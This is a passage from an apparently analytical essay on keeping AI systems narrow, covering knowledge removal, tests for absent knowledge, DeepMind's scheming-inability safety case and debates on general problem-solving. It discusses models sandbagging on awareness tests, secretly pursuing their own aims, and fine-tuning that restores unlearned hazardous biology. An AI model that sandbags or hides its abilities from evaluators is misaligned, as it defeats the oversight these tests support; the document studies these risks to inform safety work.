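The fourth step lets the method cope with labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part holds most of the biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mainly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model that they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to delete. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

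The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and biology made up 3.7% of its text. Shilov and colleagues retrained it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model that had never lost it. They did the same after filtering and after RMU:

| How they removed biology | Steps to restore it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
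| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The whole dataset contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the subject after masking or strict filtering therefore took about two-thirds as much biology as the dataset held, while restoring it after RMU took about a tenth. (Steps are a poor unit for comparing studies. One step here used more than eight times as much text on the target topic as one of O'Brien's, so these 350 steps correspond to about 3,000 of those.)

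Masking made the model slightly worse at everything else, by about as much as training it with 5% or 6% less computation would have. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Their models were far too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they measured only how well the models predicted text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to bigger models. It gave a single model separate deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. A single training run produced a model that closely matched five separately filtered models, and the method continued to perform similarly to filtering as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

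These methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the approach to existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. They added new experts, trained the router to send hazardous text to them, and then removed them. Some of the knowledge remained elsewhere in the model, so they finished with a light round of RMU. The Qwen3.5 model then scored 32.4% on WMDP-Bio, and 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the score only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone.

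That comparison is good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the hazardous knowledge back, but weaker evidence about what happens once the model is public. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts before the later fine-tuning and removes them again afterwards, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise end up in the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to reattach.

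### What would show that knowledge is absent

The obvious check is to ask the model questions about the removed subject and see whether it gets them wrong. This works fairly well for biology but much less well for situational awareness. Even in biology, the trick of picking the longest answer shows how easily a test can measure something other than knowledge.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model can do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it has both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human. After testing for both, it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have enough of them to do such harm.

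Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They judged the model's failures on the awareness tests to be moderate evidence that it doesn't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks basic awareness in deployment.

The reviewers weighed a test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without awareness fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with awareness fails it 60% of the time because its questions cover the wrong things. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50% to only 61%. Barrett and colleagues left such figures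 out of their main assessment because they would be highly subjective. More tests would help, but less so if they miss the same things.

The reviewers gave several reasons for doubt. The set of awareness tests was narrow, and DeepMind hadn't made clear whether the deployed system would have tools or accumulated memory that the tested one lacked. It also hadn't shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. An aware model that sandbags may fail as often as an unaware one, in which case failure isn't evidence that a model is unaware. A model has to suspect that it is being tested in order to sandbag, so awareness tests are least reliable for the most aware models.

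Barrett and colleagues also expect the evidence to go out of date, because awareness makes a product more useful and developers are working to increase it. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it as exploratory research, but they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

Retraining a model is a better test than questioning it. If the model relearns a subject much faster than one that never saw it, some of the knowledge was probably still there. RMU looked successful in Shilov's experiment until this test showed otherwise. Fine-tuning on correct answers should also make sandbagging harder, since it rewards a model for using what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that an ability is missing, but they caution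 that a better attack might succeed where others failed.

The retraining test is hard to apply to situational awareness. It requires a comparison model that is equally capable but has never read about AI, and training one would cost money. The fine-tuning might also teach the tested model the facts it was supposed to lack.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. A common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the model's activations. If a model fails every question about its own situation but a probe can predict from its activations whether it is being tested, the claim that it lacks awareness of its situation is doubtful. A probe could catch a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, because the model has to represent the test internally to respond to it.

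Probes are less good at proving absence. A probe that finds nothing shows only that this kind of probe can't find the concept, and one of Benson-Tilsen's Doppelgängers could be too scattered for it to detect. A positive result can also mislead. Rathi and Radford's probes separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. Rathi and Radford think these models had mostly learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, so the first result may not mean the filter failed.

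(This crude distinction turned out to be useful. One objection to filtering is that a model can't avoid a subject it doesn't recognize. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests.)

Interpretability can also help explain why a removal worked. Shilov and colleagues measured gradients and confirmed that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters. This is a better reason to trust the method than a low test score alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on what deep ignorance looks like inside a network, and they released their models partly so that others could study it.

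The most convincing evidence that a model lacks some knowledge may come from its training data rather than from tests of the model. A Go program that learned only from games against itself doesn't need to be tested for awareness of the wider world, because those games contain no information about it. The argument is weaker for a language model trained on filtered text, because its developers have to show that the remaining text doesn't imply what they removed.

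### From one topic to most of the world

All these experiments kept most of what the model would normally learn. Shilov and colleagues removed 3.7% of the text, O'Brien and colleagues removed about 9% of the documents, and Roland and colleagues removed four subjects whose combined text was about 1% the size of the rest. A minimal scope would require removing most of what the model would normally learn. A system for designing enzymes might keep 1% of human knowledge and lose almost everything about people, institutions and computers.

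Roland and colleagues came closest to removing many topics at once. Using a collection of simple children's stories on 48 topics, they increased the number of deletable topics from 4 to 20, though together these always made up 20% of the text. The topics stayed separable, with modest losses as their number grew. But even in the simplest version, deleting a topic removed little of the model's knowledge of it. A model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training, presumably because other stories use the same words and similar characters.

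Knowledge of people is probably more like those stories than like virology. Filtering worked for hazardous biology, but other researchers had found that it didn't reliably make models less toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies. What people want, fear and fall for appears in nearly every document they write, so a filter strict enough to remove it would leave very little text.

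Deletable modules don't solve this problem, because they depend on the part of the network that remains when they are deleted. In Roland's design, this core is always active and holds the general knowledge, including knowledge of language. If a developer deleted the core and kept only the enzyme module, the module wouldn't work.

One alternative is to cut down a general model. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to turn a Llama model with about a billion parameters into a smaller model specialized in Python code. They deleted the parts that seemed to matter least for Python, then trained the remainder on Python files. For a given size and accuracy, this took less data than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model.

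However, deleting parts at random worked about as well after the extra training. The researchers had found no clear division between neurons for Python and neurons for everything else, so pruning may leave much of the model's other knowledge in place. They didn't test what their Python models still knew about other subjects, the measurement that matters most for safety. They did run this kind of test on much smaller networks with artificial tasks, and the pruned networks could often recover some of a skill they were supposed to lose. When the researchers used a penalty to push whole neurons towards zero before pruning, the unwanted skill disappeared completely.

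The other alternative is to train on one domain from the beginning. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* with Mini-Enedina, a language model of 37.5 million parameters that uses a standard engineering theory of beams to analyse how rotating shafts bend. They trained it on 60,000 program-generated examples, each containing a problem in Portuguese, code to solve it, the numerical results and some checks. They used no web pages, books or conversations.

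Leitão Filho and colleagues tested the model on 6,000 further examples from the same source. Every output had the right structure and passed automatic checks of its numbers, although on the hardest problems the model ended its answer correctly only 85% of the time. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, was 1.08, where 1 is complete certainty. Much of each answer is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict and so lowers the perplexity. If 19 of every 20 tokens were completely predictable, a perplexity of 1.08 would mean that the model's uncertainty about the twentieth was equivalent to a choice among nearly five equally likely options.

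When asked about history or literature, Mini-Enedina produced repetitive, incoherent text. Leitão Filho and colleagues had hoped for a clear refusal, but they point out that nobody would mistake this output for a real answer. The output also suggests that supplying missing facts in the prompt, which worked on O'Brien's filtered models, would achieve little here because the model can't process ordinary text.

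A language model can have a very small scope, but Mini-Enedina is weaker evidence that such a model can be worth having. Its makers didn't compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, and no engineer reviewed its output. The program that generated its training data could already solve the problems.

Training on one domain may also fail where broader training would succeed. Michaud and colleagues trained simple networks to decide whether a particular set of 16 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone had learned it after two billion examples. When the researchers added four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task. The networks probably learned the easier tasks first and then combined the results.

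Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The extra breadth that helped was also very modest, just four exercises from within the same puzzle. Leitão Filho and colleagues similarly started training Mini-Enedina mostly on its easiest beam problems. Designers can write such exercises when they know which simpler skills a hard problem depends on. For drug design or a new scientific theory, identifying those skills may be a large part of the problem.

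## Whether hard problems need general problem-solving

The main argument against narrow systems as a safety measure has four premises:

1. Hard problems in a domain take general problem-solving machinery.
2. What keeps such a system narrow is its data, inputs or goal, not that machinery.
3. Changing those costs little.
4. Someone, or the system itself, will change them.

If all four premises are true, a narrow system capable enough to matter is little safer than a general one. The later premises depend on premise 1. If a drug-designing system relied entirely on methods that work only for molecules, for example, giving it data about people would not enable it to understand them.

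The best-known discussion of premise 1 is a typed debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, on 5 and 8 September 2021. They discussed whether an AI could do enough science to protect humanity from later, more dangerous AI without being dangerous itself. Yudkowsky's usual example of a useful task was designing molecule-sized machines far beyond the reach of human engineers.

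### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Designers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it incapable just by leaving blue cars out of its training, because driving either color takes almost the same skill. He thought the same was true of problem-solving at the level of new science. Whatever lets a mind invent hypotheses, plan experiments and keep a long chain of reasoning on course should work on other subjects too.

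His main evidence was the human brain. Evolution shaped it for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but people later used it to prove theorems and build nuclear reactors, even though evolution never selected for those abilities. People also design cars without having a brain region specialized for it, as the visual cortex is for vision.

He also gave a reason why training would find such general patterns. A difficult problem contains many smaller ones. Training could find a separate trick for each, but it will often first find a pattern that works for all of them, and that pattern may also work on problems that never came up in training. One such pattern is keeping the parts of a plan from undoing each other. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, gave the example of a plan that fails to do this by trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges,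 ending up with one fewer orange.

Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than premise 1. He was predicting what current training methods would find first. He said that very little is necessary across all possible designs, and that someone who understood minds deeply enough could build all sorts of oddly limited ones. He answered "Perhaps, but not by default" when he considered whether an AI could be good only at designing tiny machines, without also being superhuman at manipulating people.

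He also made a partial exception for mathematics. He thought a system might prove theorems beyond human reach by memorizing a vast number of shallow patterns through self-play and searching through combinations of them. Such a system might never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, or pursue goals in the world. He thought analysing data that the AI did not help collect, such as a file from a particle collider, was riskier than mathematics but perhaps safer than active science. An AI that plans its own experiments has to search for actions with informative consequences, and that kind of search is also useful for gaining power.

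### Ngo's replies

Ngo accepted that a sufficiently intelligent AI might need these deep patterns, but he expected a lot of useful science to come first. He thought humans were a misleading example. Genes pass on little knowledge, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours general learners. Human evolution also rewarded people for gaining power over one another. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, and its developers can train it only on mathematics. Since evolution barely selected brains for science, Ngo expected it to be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's scientific ability than one equally good at taking over the world.

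Yudkowsky warned that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex would be more inclined to assume that any mind that could see could also hear. Neither of them could describe the shared machinery in enough detail to settle which mistake was bigger.

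Ngo then suggested that researchers could measure how much the score of a system trained to design tiny machines would improve if it began to model people, compared with getting better at designing the machines. If modelling people added almost nothing, training would do little to favour it. Yudkowsky answered that humans developed nuclear power anyway, as a side effect of natural selection for other skills. Ngo thought this happened only because each generation had to learn new goals. The two moved on without resolving the disagreement.

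The side effect in Yudkowsky's example came from a broad training environment. Early humans had to find food, make tools and deal with other humans, all with one brain. The example is good evidence that varied training produces general abilities, but weaker evidence about a system trained only on molecules.

They also disagreed about whether an AI can have an ability to only a limited degree. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason well over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky pointed to a language model that, as he recalled, had been trained with a context window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. This example concerns autonomy more than scope, but it shows that a system's abilities can extend somewhat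 beyond its training.

### Shah's examples

Shah, who joined the discussion in November 2021, agreed with Yudkowsky that plans powerful enough to change the course of history require reasoning about consequences. But he expected AI systems' shallow skills to deepen gradually, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, there should be a period when AI is useful for difficult research but still too limited to take over.

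Yudkowsky asked what a safely narrow AI would do to help with alignment research. Shah suggested that one AI assistant could inspect a neural network and give its neurons names that people understand. Other assistants could rewrite a network as readable Python code, or search for inputs that make another AI behave badly. He thought a system could do such work without being very general.

Yudkowsky objected that better tools for reading networks would give people stronger evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. His objection was not that these jobs require general machinery. By then the disagreement was mostly about how hard alignment is, so the exchange provides less evidence about premise 1 than it first seems to.

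Shah's assistants also wouldn't be narrow in the sense that matters most for the safety case. They might do little planning, but to describe neurons in words that people understand, they would have to know many human concepts and a good deal about neural networks, the two subjects that designers most want to exclude.

### Theorems about agents and world models

A related mathematical question is what a competent agent must know. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem establishes much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that the best regulator always responds to a given state in the same way, and Conant and Ashby count that fixed response as a "model".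 The response could even be the same in every state, so a regulator that ignores the state entirely could count as having a model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it still performs well after many different changes to its environment. The 2025 theorem instead concerns an agent that must achieve many different goals in a single environment.

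The environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action. Each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. For example, a stiff door might open 35% of the time when a robot pushes it. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change, that the agent can see the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and always chooses the same one in the same circumstances.

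A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as opening the door and then reaching the window, or a choice between several sequences. Let n be the greatest number of steps in a goal. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent could.

Richens and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

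√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will push a door 20 times. It first turns left to bet that the door will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. When k is 6, turning right is better, because the door has a 58% chance of opening more than six times. When k is 7, turning left is better, with a 60% chance of success. An observer who sees the robot switch from right to left between these values concludes that the door opens about 7 times in 20. A robot that chooses well for every value of k has, in effect, learned how often the door opens.

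The formula gives these limits on the error:

| True probability P | Steps n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

So an agent needs a more accurate model to achieve longer goals, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. In the last row, an error of 0.005 is about five times the true probability, so the model can still be very wrong about rare events. Being switched off might be one of these. It also breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, because no action leads from being off to any other state.

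Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on failure rates. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The result doesn't cover agents with only immediate goals, meaning goals they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. Its choices only rank its actions. If it pushes the door instead of pulling it, an observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work, but pushing might work nine times in ten or once in a hundred. Longer goals reveal more because they let the observer compare the success rate of repeated pushes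 with a chosen number. An agent with only immediate goals might still have a world model, but it doesn't need one.

### Which world the model describes

The theorem supports part of Yudkowsky's case. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only a small set of simple goals, but the model it recovers contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. Limiting an agent's goals may therefore do little to limit its knowledge of that environment. If the environment includes the people in the building, an agent that can win all those bets about doors has enough information to trap someone in a room.

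But the model describes only the environment in which the goals are set. If the states are positions on a Go board, the theorem guarantees a model of Go, not of the wider world. The theorem also assumes an agent that can pursue many goals, whereas premise 1 is about hard problems. A program trained only to win at Go can't be given another goal, such as losing by exactly three points, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

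Two later papers narrow down what an agent has to know. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that no realistic agent is equally good at every goal. If an agent performs one step 1% worse than the best agent, and a goal requires 500 repetitions of that step, it will succeed less than 1% as often as the best agent. They therefore prove a separate guarantee for each transition, which holds where the agent does well on goals that depend on that transition. An agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of everything its goals don't depend on. For an agent that shops online, logging in and submitting the order may matter far more than the rest of the website.

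*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extended theorem defines goals by what really happens, whether or not the agent can tell, so an agent would have to learn about things it can't observe. That would make it harder to keep a system narrow. But Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks identical, it needs to know nothing about that world.

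Designers could apply this when writing a goal. "Make the patient recover" refers to the patient, while "make this simulated molecule bind to this simulated protein" refers only to numbers in a simulator. If an agent pursues the second goal, even over many steps, these theorems don't imply that it has learned about patients. They can't rule it out either, because they all set only a minimum for what an agent knows.

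The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that a system needs further knowledge to cope with change. Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse where temperature and humidity rise and fall together. It can meet its targets by modelling how each of its controls affects both. If someone installs a humidifier, it may also need to model whether humidity affects temperature or the other way round. Richens and colleagues confirm that handling new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Research often creates new conditions, so an AI that does research probably needs this causal knowledge, though that knowledge could still be limited to greenhouses.

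### The Othello experiments

Researchers have also looked for world models inside trained networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them between their own. The training data contained only lists of moves, with each move written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, each standing for a square where a player can place a disc. It included neither the rules nor any description of the board.

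After the model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorized the games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. They included the untrained network because a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. For a stronger test, they changed the activations so that the probe read one square as black instead of white, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered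 board, so it was using the representation.

Simple linear probes worked poorly in these experiments, but later work, including *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network represents the board linearly. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game for *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and all seven recovered the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

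Whether this counts as a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers still use the term in several ways. Richens and colleagues reserve it for a model that predicts the results of actions, and they treat a representation of the board alone as less than a world model. The Othello network seems to have some of both. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it updates its representation of the board after each move, then uses that representation to predict legal moves.

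This is good evidence that a network can build a real model of its domain without building one of anything else. The probes tested only for the board, so they can't rule out other knowledge, but random legal moves contain no information about people. Li and colleagues also trained a version on human championship games. Learning what strong players tend to do could have helped that network predict moves, and would be a very crude model of people.

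Predicting legal moves is easy, however, since a short program can do it perfectly. The experiments show that a system's world model can be limited to its domain, but they don't show how hard a problem such a system can solve.

### AlphaFold as a counterexample

AlphaFold is a better test, because predicting protein structures was a famous scientific problem. Yudkowsky said he had expected in 2008 that superintelligent AI could solve it, though some people doubted that it could. But he couldn't have said then that a system well below human general intelligence would solve it by 2021.

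That is a problem for his side of the debate. If premise 1 rests on an understanding of which problems need general machinery, that understanding should help predict which ones narrow systems will solve. Ngo asked what separates protein folding from designing a tiny machine that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought this question might be crucial. He said that if the two tasks weren't different in kind, people might be able to design such machines just as safely with a later version of AlphaFold. He didn't believe this, but he gave no detailed account of the difference.

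His remarks about science suggest part of one. AlphaFold only predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It doesn't decide which protein matters, run an experiment or change its plan when the experiment fails. Ngo had compared this kind of work to the visual cortex, which recognizes objects without searching for ways to achieve something. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that no animal consists entirely of a visual cortex.

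AlphaFold is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every important scientific problem needs general problem-solving. Running a whole research programme may still need it, since biologists supply the general problem-solving around AlphaFold. Ngo saw this as an advantage of narrow systems, because a less general AI can achieve much more if people fill in the gaps.

### What counts as hard

Premise 1 is true by definition if a problem counts as hard only when no narrow system can solve it. After AlphaFold, a defender of the premise could use that definition to argue that protein folding was not hard in the relevant sense, but we could not then use the premise to determine whether designing a drug is hard.

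Defining hard problems as those that are difficult for people works no better. Chess is difficult for people, but narrow programs have played it better than people for decades. If difficulty were measured by how many years experts have failed to solve a problem, protein folding would count as hard, and premise 1 would be false.

A more useful definition would describe what the task gives a system to learn from. Protein prediction comes with many solved examples. Go and formal mathematics have quick, automatic ways to check an answer. Finding a treatment for a poorly understood disease has neither, and the results of each experiment determine what to try next. Researchers can assess these features before building a system, without knowing how it will work, so evidence could then disprove Premise 1.

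On this definition, premise 1 is plausible but unproven. AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof all worked on tasks with solved examples or automatic checks, as we would expect if the premise were true. But developers tend to choose such tasks first, so we would probably see much the same pattern if it were false. The success of general models doesn't settle the question either, because narrow systems might also have been able to solve the same problems.

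Whether a hard problem needs a general system also depends on how far people can divide it into easier ones. A drug programme includes predicting a protein's shape, finding molecules that bind to it and estimating which of them are poisonous. With enough data, narrow systems could do each of these tasks, and people could connect the results and choose the next experiment. Even where one system has to combine several skills, they may all come from the same domain, as they did in the digit puzzle that Michaud and colleagues used.

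## How a narrow system could be turned into a general one

Even if hard problems need general problem-solving machinery, a narrow system that solves them might still be far from general. According to premise 2, only the data, inputs or goal keep such a system narrow. According to premise 3, changing those takes few resources. Both premises are vague until someone specifies which resources count, and whether "the system" is a learning method or a finished product.

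### Four ways to measure a small change

A change can be small in lines of code, training compute, new data or time, and a change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tried nine minor changes to the rules of chess. One of them made stalemate, where a player isn't in check but has no legal move, a win for the player who forces it instead of a draw. In a program that scores finished games, that might be a one-line edit. But the researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for every set of rules. Each run took a million steps, with 4,096 positions per step, and their sampling rate implies that AlphaZero generated about 34 billion positions by playing itself, with no data from people.

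Training time can be an especially misleading measure of how much computation a system needed. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. During those hours, 5,000 specialized processors generated games, which would have taken one processor more than two years.

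*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience, rather than as the skills themselves. By this standard, a superb chess network is close to general only if it can learn other things from little experience. The rule-change study doesn't test this, because each network started from scratch and couldn't use what an earlier one had learned.

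### Keeping the algorithm and changing the data

Older chess programs are counterexamples to premise 2. Human experts chose the features that Deep Blue and Stockfish used to judge a position, and programmers tuned the search to chess. Silver and colleagues point out that applying such programs to other problems would take significant human effort.

DeepMind's later programs fit the premise much better. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a program that learned Go by playing itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

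AlphaZero followed two months later. Some of the changes removed features that suited only Go. For example, AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect who is winning. AlphaZero couldn't rely on this symmetry because chess pawns move only forwards. It also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. The researchers had to encode each game's board and moves, but otherwise used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

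AlphaZero still needed a perfect simulator of each game. Its search used the simulator to update the board after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses of the simulator with a model it learned for itself. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record for average scores on 57 Atari video games, which it played from the picture on the screen.

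| Change | Edits to the program | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess to chess with stalemate as a win | One rule | 1 million steps from scratch |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Remove Go-specific shortcuts, allow draws, encode new boards and moves | 700,000 steps from scratch for each game |
| AlphaZero to MuZero | Learn a model of the game, allow one player and rewards during play | 1 million steps for each game |

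The step to MuZero matters most for closed domains because AlphaZero's need for a simulator had helped confine it to them. MuZero needs only observations, actions and a score, and Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped this would make real-world applications possible. The method didn't directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker, and the researchers adjusted some settings by hand. Training on an Atari game took 12 hours, but MuZero came two years after AlphaZero, and a count of lines of code leaves out the research needed to work out what to write.

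An algorithm can be general while each system it produces is narrow. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each board game, and the Go network couldn't play chess. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) similarly distinguishes learning from competence. A released AI system can be fixed software that performs its task well and never learns anything else.

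There is good reason not to treat retraining as a small modification. Running AlphaZero's algorithm on chess creates a new system rather than a broader Go player, because the chess network uses nothing the Go network learned. If that counted as a small modification, so would deleting any program from a computer and installing a different one.

The objection is less reassuring about the learning algorithm. If a laboratory publishes a better algorithm for learning chemistry, the same algorithm may also be better for learning everything else. How much this matters depends on what methods other developers already have.

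Developers who build narrow systems with transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, already have the general method. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes training transformers to predict the next token of a protein, much as a language model predicts the next word. The models for amino acid sequences were trained on about 71 billion tokens. A developer could train a language model with much the same code, but that code is already widely available, so another protein model adds little to the risk.

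Protein models may not need to be very large. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) trained a model with 35 million parameters that predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion. Designers could use this to keep a system narrow by making its network just big enough for proteins. The network would probably have to grow before it could learn much about the rest of the world, and whoever widened it would have to pay to train the larger version.

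Premise 2 therefore describes some modern learning algorithms well but the trained systems poorly, because a trained network's weights are also machinery and may work only for Go.

Some weights do carry over to new kinds of data. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers took GPT-2, which had learned from text, froze most of its weights, and retrained only the input and output layers and a few small parts. On tasks including image classification and predicting how proteins fold, it performed comparably to networks trained entirely from scratch. However, the experiment adapted a broadly trained model to narrow tasks, and turning a protein model into a general one would require transfer in the other direction.

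### An illustrative calculation

The amount of transfer can make a hundredfold difference to the cost of adding a domain. The numbers in this example are invented. Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. A protein model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.

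Suppose the developer wants to add a second domain that would also take 1 trillion tokens to learn from scratch. If the model's existing skills cover nearly all of what the new domain requires, 10 billion tokens might be enough. Training on them would take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1% of the original number. If none of those skills transfer, the second domain would take as many operations as the first. The last column shows how long the training would take on one processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

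| New training that transfer saves | New tokens | Cost compared with the original | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 billion | 1% | 17 days |
| 90% | 100 billion | 10% | 6 months |
| 50% | 500 billion | 50% | 2.4 years |
| None | 1 trillion | 100% | 4.8 years |

A company with 100 such processors could complete even the work in the last row in 17 days. Poor transfer would stop most individuals, but a company that could afford to train the model could also afford this expense.

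One extra domain doesn't make a system general, though. Adding 100 domains at 1% each would take as much compute as the original training, and the model would have to fit them all into the same 10 billion parameters without losing its skill with proteins. Later domains might need less compute if the earlier ones helped. The 1% estimate is also too high where the knowledge is already in the weights, as it was when fine-tuning quickly restored the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

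### Carrying out plans that people used to read

Adding a scaffold requires no training. Suppose a system writes plans, and a person reads them and decides what to do. A programmer can turn this system from what Karnofsky calls a tool into what he calls an agent by replacing the person with a loop that carries out the first step, returns the result to the system and prompts it for the next step.

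How much danger this adds depends on how much protection the person was providing. In a conversation that a colleague later paraphrased, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the danger lies in the search for powerful plans, whether or not the system that finds them also acts. Of all the possible plans for curing cancer, he expected most of the workable ones to involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources to conflict with what people value.

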